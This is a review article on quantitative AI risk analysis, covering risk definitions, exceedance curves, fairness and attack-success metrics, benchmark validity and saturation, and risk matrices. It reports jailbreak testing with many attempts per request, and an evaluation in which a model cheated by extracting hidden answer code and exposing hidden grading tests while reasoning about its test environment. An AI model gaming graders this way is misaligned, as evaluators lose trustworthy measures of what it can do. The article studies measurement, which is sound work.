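# Open problems in quantitative AI risk analysis: metrics, data and computable models of risk

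## What does it mean to put a number on an AI risk?

Quantitative AI risk analysis attempts to estimate numerically how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how great that harm would be. It takes its tools from older fields, including nuclear engineering and finance. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes it from qualitative assessment, in which an assessor concludes that a risk is "small" or bigger than another risk, while a quantitative analyst computes the probability and consequences of the ways a system could fail. Labels such as "small" are easier to produce and harder to mistake for measurements, but nobody can add them up or weigh them against the cost of a safeguard.

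Researchers have approached this question from two sides. In 2022, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards at IBM asked how an organisation could quantify the risks of an AI model built by someone else, without access to the developers or knowledge of how they had built it. They compared the task to a home inspection. They studied AI in ordinary use, where data are plentiful because a deployed system may make thousands of decisions a week that an analyst can sample.

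Data on the most severe harms from AI are scarce because no such catastrophes have happened for analysts to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists what remains unresolved at each stage of managing risks from frontier AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents an agenda that grew out of a workshop of 22 experts. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some of the ways people could lose control of an AI system, but it does not cover algorithmic bias.

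### The parts of a risk

According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), writers on AI often treat "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as synonyms, although the words have different meanings in their original fields. An example helps to keep them apart. An employer advertises a job, several hundred people send résumés, and an AI system ranks the résumés so that a recruiter reads only the top fifty.

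A hazard is a source of possible harm. In the screening system, it could be a tendency to rank résumés with certain names below equally good résumés with other names. This tendency exists even if no employer uses the system, and by itself it hurts no one. Harm is the damage that occurs, such as a qualified applicant missing an interview and the wages that might have followed. Exposure means the people and things the hazard can reach, here everyone who applies through the system. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to the hazard. An applicant whose savings are about to run out is more vulnerable to a rejection than an applicant with two other offers.

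Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, took this scheme of hazard, exposure and vulnerability from disaster planning. A town can't prevent an earthquake, but it can reduce exposure by keeping people out of the danger zone, or vulnerability by enforcing a stricter building code. They use the scheme to explain why very different AI systems can all count as high-risk. A system that manages road traffic is high-risk because of the hazard, since a malfunction can kill. A recommender system on a very large platform may do little to any one user, but tens of millions of users are exposed to it. Robots in elderly care call for caution because the people who depend on them are vulnerable.

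Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, for a stated system, setting and period. The EU's AI Act defines risk in similar terms, as does ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines it more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including gains. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise the narrower definition because the aim for frontier AI is to protect people.

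Both quantities are hard to define. A probability refers to a particular event, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show how much it depends on which event the analyst chooses. Suppose the screening system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant once in 10,000 applications, and the employer receives 50,000 applications a year. The probability of harm is 0.01 per cent per application, but the probability of at least one wrongful rejection during the year is above 99 per cent if the errors are independent. They may well not be, since one model repeats the same mistake on the same kind of résumé. In that case the average is still five wrongful rejections a year, but more years have none and some have dozens. A company that wants a low figure can quote the probability per application, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of such "risk hacking"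 where firms assess their own systems.

Severity has to be measured in some unit. Lost wages can be measured in money, but it is not obvious that the wrong of discrimination can. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission took the view that the effect on fundamental rights could not be quantified in money. Yet courts do award money for violations of rights. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which EU judges ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Where no monetary value seems right, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously each one interferes with a right. A ranking is often easier to defend than a monetary value, but ranks cannot sensibly be multiplied, and probability and severity are usually combined by multiplying them.

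### Three questions and a sum

The standard formal account of risk predates the AI debate and comes from people who worked on nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguished risk from uncertainty, which need not involve any loss, and from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, for example, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in the Queen Elizabeth. They argued that analysing a risk means answering three questions: What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences?

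Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. It has a probability, *p*, and a consequence, *x*, which measures the damage. The risk is the complete list of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Removing the probabilities leaves the hazard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this scheme to AI, using scenarios that AI causes or makes worse.

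Here is a possible short list for the employer with the screening system, with invented figures. The scenarios are mutually exclusive, as Kaplan and Garrick require, so no year is counted twice.

| What happens during the year | Probability | Loss to the employer | Probability × loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some rejected applicants complain and the employer settles | 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.555 |
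| A regulator finds a disparity and orders changes | 0.05 | $1 million | $50,000 | 0.055 |
| Rejected applicants win a class action | 0.005 | $20 million | $100,000 | 0.005 |

The expected loss is the sum of each probability times its loss, p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ, which here comes to $160,000 a year. This is the most common way to turn a list of scenarios into one number. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual monitoring of AI systems, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. Expected losses from different systems can be added together, and an employer can compare them with the price of an audit. An insurer with thousands of similar clients will pay out close to the expected loss per client.

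A single employer will not lose $160,000 in any year; it will lose nothing, $20,000, or one of the two large sums. The least likely scenario also contributes more than half of the total, so the answer depends most on the probability for which the employer has the least evidence. The list includes only the employer's losses. Applicants' lost wages would need a separate column, and a system that costs the firm little could still cost the people it rejects a lot.

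### Equal averages, unequal risks

A 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $10 million has the same expected loss as a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing $100 billion. Both come to $1 million a year, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. A large company can pay $10 million out of reserves and carry on. A loss of $100 billion could bankrupt the company responsible and leave most of its victims without compensation. Over thirty years, the $10 million loss would probably occur about three times, and managers would learn to guard against it. The chance that the $100 billion loss would occur even once in that time is about 3 in 10,000, so thirty years without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right.

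Kaplan and Garrick objected for this reason to the formula "risk is probability times consequence". They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and to keep the whole list of scenarios. They ordered the scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities starting from the worst, as in the last column of the table above. The result is an exceedance curve, which they called a risk curve. For each size of loss, it gives the probability of losing at least that much. The best-known early examples come from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. They plot frequency against number of deaths.

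On such a graph, the frequent loss is a short, high step, because the probability of losing at least a given amount is 0.1 up to $10 million and zero beyond. The rare loss is a very long, low step. The area under an exceedance curve equals the expected loss, so the two steps have the same area and differ only in shape. The curves cross at $10 million. The frequent loss is the greater danger below that amount and the rare loss is above it, which is why Kaplan and Garrick denied that one can always call one risk bigger than another.

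A curve is awkward to put in a contract or regulation. People in finance use shorter summaries of its tail, the part where the large losses are. Value at risk at 99 per cent is the smallest amount that an organisation's losses have at least a 99 per cent chance of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk at 99 per cent is the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of years. Ziosi and colleagues list both as established ways to express risk from a distribution of consequences, but they found little research on any risk measures for frontier AI.

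| | Frequent loss | Rare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Size of loss | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of losing $1 billion or more | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Value at risk, 99 per cent | $10 million | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99 per cent | $10 million | $100 million |

Value at risk is correctly zero here, because more than 99 years out of 100 pass without the rare loss. Conditional value at risk includes that loss because it averages the worst 1% of years. Of 100,000 typical years, the worst 1,000 include one with a loss of $100 billion and 999 with none, so their average loss is $100 million. This makes conditional value at risk a much better summary of catastrophic harm, but it is only as good as the probability used to calculate it. If the true annual chance were 1 in 10,000 instead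 of 1 in 100,000, the figure would be $1 billion.

Gasiola and colleagues see the same flaw in using expected loss as a basis for law, since an extreme harm with a low enough probability would fall into the lowest risk class. They propose assessing severity first and estimating probabilities only for systems that could cause grave harm. This is a sensible way to allocate work, but it doesn't settle how improbable a grave harm must be before anyone may disregard it.

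### Chance and ignorance

The question "How likely?" can obscure the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. The result of rolling a fair die is uncertain even though everyone knows the odds, and more study will not reduce that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when nobody has checked whether the die is fair, and evidence can reduce it.

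*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang et al., 2026) examines 21 metrics for fairness in hiring, of which 20 measure the size of a disparity and only one is a probability. The paper then re-analyses a 2024 experiment in which language models ranked résumés for real job advertisements. The experimenters had attached names that signal race and gender to otherwise equal résumés, so any systematic difference in ranking came from the names. The measure was disparate impact, the selection rate of the less-selected group divided by that of the more-selected group. Under a rule of thumb rooted in legal precedent, a ratio below 0.8 indicates discrimination.

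When one of the models, GritLM, chose the top fifty from résumés with white men's and Black men's names, the average ratio was 0.763, and individual cases ranged from 0.042 to 1. The ratio fell below 0.8 in 55.4 per cent of cases, and repeated resampling of the data gave a 95 per cent interval of 54.1 to 56.7 per cent. We therefore know the rate of discriminatory results to within one or two percentage points, but can predict whether the next vacancy will show one only slightly better than chance.

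Wilson and colleagues then changed the threshold to a ratio of about 0.67. This corresponds to a split of 20 to 30, the smallest statistically significant imbalance when fifty places are divided between two groups. By that standard GritLM discriminated in only 20.7 per cent of cases. They treat the choice of threshold as epistemic uncertainty and suggest reporting the probability of harm as a range, from 19.67 to 56.70 per cent. The range is far more informative than either figure alone, but much of its width reflects disagreement over what counts as harm rather than ignorance about GritLM. A court or a legislature could settle that disagreement, but testing more résumés would not. An employer could, however, collect data to check whether real applicant pools resemble the experimental ones.

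Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, a degree of belief. An analyst can then use probability to express how uncertain she is about a frequency. Instead of giving the class action a flat 0.005, she might be 90 per cent confident that such suits would succeed no more than once in fifty years of operation. Doing this for every scenario turns the single exceedance curve into a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick thought the whole family was needed to express a risk fully.

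Researchers dispute whether this works when there are almost no data. Zanotti and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI the uncertainty is often too severe to quantify. It is easy to foresee that somebody will trick a code-writing system into producing malware, but it is not clear how to assign a probability to that before many people use the system. Kaplan and Garrick had already answered this objection, writing that with insufficient data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They have a point, since whoever releases a system is acting as if the probability were low enough. But reducing a belief to one figure can discard important information. Suppose an expert finds it equally plausible that the yearly chance of some disaster is 1 in 1,000 and that it is 1 in 10 million. Her average is about 1 in 2,000, which matches neither possibility and leaves out the most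 useful thing she knows, that it would be worth finding out which is true.

Scenarios that nobody has thought of are harder to account for. Kaplan and Garrick add a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and estimate its frequency from the fact that no such event has yet occurred. That evidence carries some weight for reactors, because those of similar design accumulate many years of operation. A new AI model has no such record, and experience with its predecessors is relevant only to the extent that the new model resembles them.

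### With the system and without it

All the figures so far describe absolute risk, the total for a stated system, setting and period. Much of the debate about AI turns on another quantity, the difference that the AI makes. Human recruiters discriminate too. If they wrongly reject 8 qualified applicants in every 1,000 and the screening system wrongly rejects 5, the absolute risk of the new arrangement is 5 in 1,000. The baseline, meaning the risk without the AI system, was 8 in 1,000. The change is a reduction of 3, and an employer who looked only at the system's own errors would miss the improvement. (The 5 may also be different people from the 8, which an average does not show.)

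For severe harms, the change is usually an increase. Uplift is the increase over baseline, in success or in harm, that AI assistance causes. The baseline for attacks on hospitals' computers, for example, includes those that criminals carried out before language models existed. Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which analysts first estimate the baseline from historical data and then estimate how far AI raises the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success or the damage they do. It matters whether the result is a ratio or a difference, because "twice as likely" can describe very different increases in risk. An AI system that doubles a yearly probability of 1 in a million adds 1 in a million, while one that doubles a yearly probability of 1 in 10 adds 1 in 10.

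The baseline is also getting harder to observe. Experts at the workshop expected records of attacks made without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt it in their ordinary work, often without leaving evidence that they used it. The only way to know what people can do unaided may then be to recruit participants and test them. Analysts must also decide what "without the system" means once several similar systems are on the market. If each developer measures uplift against a baseline that includes its competitors' models, each can truthfully report a small increase while the absolute risk keeps rising.

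## Why do current metrics fail to measure risk?

A metric is a defined procedure for assigning a number to some property of an AI system. Developers publish many such numbers with each new model, often under the heading of "safety", but a bad score does not necessarily mean a high risk. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) lists five properties that a metric should have before an assessor relies on it.

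A reliable metric gives the same value for an unchanged system, no matter who measures it. A valid metric measures what the assessor wants to know. A metric is significant, as the term is used here, if a difference between two models' scores reflects a meaningful difference in risk. It is applicable if it works for several types of model, so that a bank could compare a decision tree with a neural network. It is monotonic if improving a model in the relevant respect improves its score.

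A metric can be unreliable because small details of a test can change the result. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda drawn up around a conference on AI safety, notes that tests of AI systems' values can produce very different results depending on simple features of the experiment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a formatting problem in multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. The testing software asked each model to put its answer in a set form, with "$LETTERS" standing for the options it chose. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software would have counted these clear answers as missing if the evaluators had not removed the sign before scoring. Those models would then have looked less knowledgeable about biology than they were, and therefore less dangerous. Results of this kind informed the developer's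 conclusion that Beam has only a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons.

### Seventy ways to measure fairness

Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 metrics for fairness alone. Many are reliable, because they are simple ratios that any two assessors would calculate identically, but the same model can be fair by one metric and unfair by another.

Suppose the résumé-screening system receives 100 applications from each of two groups. Fifty applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. The system recommends 40 people from group A and 16 from group B, all of them qualified.

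| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended, all qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 40% | 16% |
| Share of qualified applicants recommended | 80% | 80% |

One common metric, equal opportunity, compares qualified applicants' chances of being selected. These are 80 per cent in both groups, so the system is fair by that standard. But it fails another metric, disparate impact, which compares the selection rates of all applicants. The ratio of those rates is 16 to 40, or 0.4, which is half the 0.8 that the legal rule of thumb requires.

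The employer could reach 0.8 by recommending only 20 people from group A, but qualified applicants from group A would then have a 40 per cent chance of being recommended, compared with 80 per cent for those from group B. It could instead recommend 32 people from group B, but at least 12 of them would be unqualified. Adjusting the software can't remove this conflict, which comes from the different numbers of qualified people in the two groups.

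Which metric is valid depends partly on where those numbers came from. If "qualified" means that past managers rated similar people highly, and those managers were prejudiced, then equal opportunity repeats their prejudice, which disparate impact would reveal. If the label refers to a licence that the job legally requires, equal opportunity looks like the better choice. A legislature can choose the metric for everyone. New York City did this when it required independent audits of hiring software to include disparate impact, though Piorkowski and colleagues note that the city set no value that a system had to reach.

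Even the right fairness metric would not measure risk, because it leaves out how many people are harmed and how severely. A ratio of 0.4 is the same whether 200 or 200,000 people apply, and whether a rejected applicant loses a summer job or a career.

### One attempt or a hundred

One of the most common safety metrics for language models is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set that testers can get the model to comply with. For example, they might ask for help building a phishing website. Testers often use a jailbreak, a change to the wording or settings meant to overcome the model's refusals.

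The name covers several different quantities, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show. Some researchers make one attempt per request. Others make many and count a success if any of them works. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 98 per cent chance in 392. A reader who saw only the three percentages might think they described three very different models.

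The paper that introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation reported that it succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to Meta's language model Llama 2, compared with 31 per cent for an older method. But the new method's result used the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older method had only one response. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one. They also put each of 160 questions repeatedly to a smaller version of Llama 2, without a jailbreak. Within 50 attempts, at a setting that made its answers highly random, the model gave at least one answer that counted as a success for 83 per cent of the questions. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaks, although it used a different judge to score the answers.

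The formula can't convert one kind of rate into the other using only an average success rate. Suppose one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average is again 1 per cent per attempt, but the share of requests that work at least once in 100 attempts is also 1 per cent, not the 63 per cent the formula gives. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiments. Making the model's answers more random left the one-attempt success rate at about 20 per cent, except at the highest settings. But the success rate over 49 attempts rose considerably, because many requests that had almost no chance of working now had a slight one.

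Somebody also has to decide whether an answer counts as a success. With thousands of answers to read, testers usually leave this to another language model, known as the judge. If the true success rate is α, the rate that testers can expect to observe is:

(share of real successes the judge detects) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent, with a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time about each. If the judge detects 76 per cent of successful attacks on the first model and counts 16 per cent of failed ones as successes, the observed rate is 46 per cent. If those figures are 90 and 30 per cent for the second model, the observed rate is 60 per cent. The second model then looks less safe by 14 percentage points, although the judge's errors account for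 the whole difference. This can happen in practice when the judge mistakes one model's unusual way of refusing for compliance.

The requests themselves may be a poor sample of harmful requests. One well-known set includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

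Testers could fix most of these faults by agreeing on a number of attempts, checking the judge separately for each model and writing better requests, but the results would still leave out severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79 per cent of them reduced safety to a pass rate and ignored how bad a failure would be. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a biology benchmark, criticises most earlier ones in that field for not separating knowledge that could lead to catastrophe from knowledge that has both good and bad uses, or from harmless knowledge. A model that refuses 99 questions out of 100 gets the same pass rate whether the one it answered came from a school textbook or was the most dangerous in the set.

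### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon by giving it software tasks and recording how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete in half of its attempts. The metric is attractive because its unit is easy to understand and, unlike a percentage, it has no maximum.

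In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others its intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

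| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

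Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do honest work. But it gives the same zero to a model that cannot finish a task and a model that breaks into the grading software, and the second is clearly more worrying for cyberattack risk. Scored this way, the time horizon does not always rise with risk, because a new model could be better at finding flaws in computer systems and still have a shorter time horizon.

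METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable, but a trend is weakest as evidence of whether a new model has departed from it. METR also observed the model reasoning about its test environment, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently outside it.

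### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, and its construct validity is the degree to which the score measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, is the largest study of benchmarks' construct validity. The review started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed the plainly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine specialists then reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

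Most of the articles (78.2 per cent) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers usually could not tell whether a small lead was real. Just over half (53.4 per cent) gave any evidence that the benchmark had construct validity, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-life tasks.

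These figures are based on what researchers wrote, and a benchmark may be valid even if its inventors never tried to show it. The specialists also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them reviewed the same article, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But the broad picture is still convincing, because the shortfalls are too large for moderate disagreement to explain.

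A sensible test can mislead. Many benchmarks, for example, take questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues observe that a model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI two checks that psychologists use to see whether tests of intelligence and personality measure what they are meant to. Convergent validity means that models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning, for example, should tend to do well on others. Discriminant validity means that scores on those benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for something else. This second check is important for dangerous capabilities.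 If scores on a test of hazardous biology simply rise and fall with scores on general science, the test may be measuring general ability rather than a specific ability in hazardous biology.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) questions whether accuracy on written biology questions predicts success in a laboratory. Someone who knows every step of a procedure can still contaminate the sample. Scores may also be too high because a model saw similar questions during training, and some tests that ask a model to analyse genetic sequences can be passed by looking at simple features such as sequence length. The dollar signs in the Beam tests, by contrast, would have lowered scores. An analyst who does not know which errors are present cannot safely treat a score as even an upper or lower limit on the hazard.

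### When every model gets top marks

A valid benchmark can also stop being informative because the best models all do equally well. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top scores are near the highest yet achieved and are too close together to tell the models apart. They studied 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each one they divided the gap between the best score and the fifth best by the standard error of that gap, which is a measure of how much it could vary by chance. They turned the result, *R*, into a saturation index:

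S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends on how the standard error is calculated. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95 per cent and the fifth scores 93. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, as the sample size so that the largest benchmarks do not dominate the results. This gives an index of 0.93, or very high saturation. Using all 400 questions would give 0.24, which is low. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3 per cent stayed in the same category out of five. Their evidence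 on which benchmarks are more saturated is therefore stronger than their evidence that nearly half are saturated.

They also found that keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

Tests more closely related to safety are also becoming saturated. Think Fast is a collection of 37 benchmarks for estimating how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This ability matters for oversight because developers can monitor written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37 benchmarks, whereas the earlier GPT-5.5 had saturated four. The testers' usual method of fitting a curve to the results became less suitable, so they added ten made-up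 benchmarks with longer tasks to get a rough estimate.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is welcome if it means that models have mastered a useful task. For a dangerous task, it is at least a clear warning. But the next model may be far more capable and still can't score more than 100 per cent, so the benchmark stops measuring increases in the hazard just as the hazard becomes serious.

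### Adding the scores together

A manager who has to approve or reject a system may not want to read forty separate metrics, so Piorkowski and colleagues expect demand for summary scores. They say users should be able to understand a summary score and see how each metric contributed to it. The score should also take account of context, since fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that looks for defects in manufactured parts.

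The simplest summary of several risk scores is a weighted average. Suppose an assessor scores two screening systems from 0 to 100 on each of the five kinds of risk that Piorkowski and colleagues discuss, and weights the five kinds equally.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 95 | 75 |
| Fairness | 95 | 75 |
| Privacy | 5 | 75 |
| Resistance to attack | 95 | 75 |
| Explainability | 95 | 75 |
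| Average | 77 | 75 |

System A ranks first, although its privacy score of 5 might mean that any visitor to the website can extract applicants' medical histories. Averaging lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another, but good explanations don't help a person whose records have leaked. Attackers will also target the weakest area. Giving privacy more weight would reverse this result, but a good privacy score would then offset a different weakness in another system.

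Car inspectors set a minimum for each essential part, so excellent headlights cannot make up for failed brakes. A buyer could do the same with AI metrics, but she would have to choose the minimums, and Piorkowski and colleagues observe that acceptable values usually depend on the use. Adapting the weights or minimums to each use also makes scores harder to compare across systems, and easy comparison was much of the reason for having a single number.

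The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has devised a score for flaws in AI agents. Jackson and colleagues mention it as an AI-specific addition to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. In version 0.5 of the AI score, from 2025, an assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10, and then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten features that could make the flaw more serious, such as autonomy, memory and the use of tools. The final score is the average of the CVSS score and the agent's total, multiplied by a factor that is lower for flaws that attackers have not yet exploited.

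This procedure is easy to explain and takes some account of context, but averaging can give a severe flaw and a minor one the same score. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10, in an agent with 2 points for its features, gets (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 before the multiplication. So does a flaw with a CVSS score of 2 in an agent with all ten points. On the CVSS scale, a 10 is "critical" and a 6 is "medium". The final number ranks flaws for repair, but it has no unit, such as incidents per year or dollars lost, so no one can check it against events.

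### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations summarise risk with a matrix. They rate the probability and consequences of each hazard as low or high, then read the overall rating from a grid. Unlike most metrics, a matrix includes both parts of a risk. Ziosi and colleagues list it among the common techniques for combining qualitative ratings, but warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

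The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the classic criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). In the smallest possible matrix, probability and loss each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5.

| | Loss below 0.5 | Loss above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.5 | Medium | High |
| Probability below 0.5 | Low | Medium |

A hazard with a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.49 falls in the low cell, with an expected loss of 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. A hazard with a probability of 0.51 and a loss of 0.02 falls in a medium cell, but its expected loss is about 0.01. An organisation that followed these ratings would deal first with the medium hazard, whose expected loss is about one twenty-fourth that of the low hazard.

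Cox showed that such cases can be the rule, rather than rare accidents near the boundaries, when probability and loss move in opposite directions. Suppose the probability and loss of every hazard on the list add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 for each has an expected loss of 0.14 and is rated low. One with a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.10 has an expected loss of only 0.065 but is rated medium, and swapping those two numbers gives the same result. Every low hazard on this list has a larger expected loss than every medium one. Cox called matrices in such conditions "worse than useless", since tossing a coin would rank the hazards better.

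Harms from AI often follow this pattern because small harms tend to be frequent and very large ones rare, as in the earlier example of the employer's possible losses. A finer grid reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. If each cell covers a tenfold range of both probability and loss, two hazards in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss.

A risk matrix can still help a committee discuss hazards and notice where its members disagree. But placing a hazard in the grid is guesswork without good estimates of its probability and severity. Anyone who has those estimates could multiply them instead, or keep the full list of scenarios with their probabilities and consequences, as Kaplan and Garrick advised.

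### What the scores are good for

The case for metrics is mostly practical. A computer can run a benchmark overnight on every new version of a model, whereas Ziosi and colleagues note that realistic evaluations are often slow and expensive, especially when they need many qualified participants. A number is also easier to enforce than a description. Piorkowski and colleagues point to US law, which limits how much energy a refrigerator of a given size may use in a year. A manufacturer knows exactly what to measure and what result to achieve. That system took decades to develop, and the early work on it was worthwhile even though the first meters were crude.

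Good metrics can be fairly repeatable as well. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of its time-horizon test, with different tasks and different software for running them. The estimates for 14 existing models changed somewhat, but they generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. This is encouraging, because the two changes could easily have produced unrelated numbers. However, METR couldn't repeat all of its earlier estimates, which covered 33 models, because some models were no longer available and others needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

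Metrics are most useful as evidence that a capability exists. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network even once, that shows it can, and no probability estimate is needed. Failure is weaker evidence that a capability is absent because, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, evaluators may allow a model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted benchmarks designed around particular risk scenarios and welcomed a move towards open-ended tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

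Better tests would tell an analyst more about a model's capabilities, but risk also depends on how the model is deployed. For example, a model might give useful help with one in every 10,000 requests for a phishing website. A company that uses it internally might see 100 such requests a year, while a public chatbot might receive five million. The expected number of successes per year is 0.01 for the company and 500 for the chatbot, although the model and its attack success rate are the same.

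The 500 successes would not all lead to crimes, either. Some of the people asking are curious, or are researchers testing the model. Others could have found the same instructions with a search engine, so the AI gives them little extra help. Of those who build a site, some will fool nobody, while one might empty a hospital's accounts. To estimate the harm, an analyst needs to know how many people try, how many of them intend to act, how much the help improves their chances, and what their victims lose. Researchers have begun to use scores from hacking benchmarks such as Cybench and BountyBench in such estimates, but the other inputs have to come from outside the benchmarks.

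## What can testing show about failures too rare to observe?

The phishing example assumed we knew that the model helps with one request in 10,000. For more serious failures, testers often run thousands of tests without seeing any. Seeing no failures limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but does not show that it is zero.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails any one test. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

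(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

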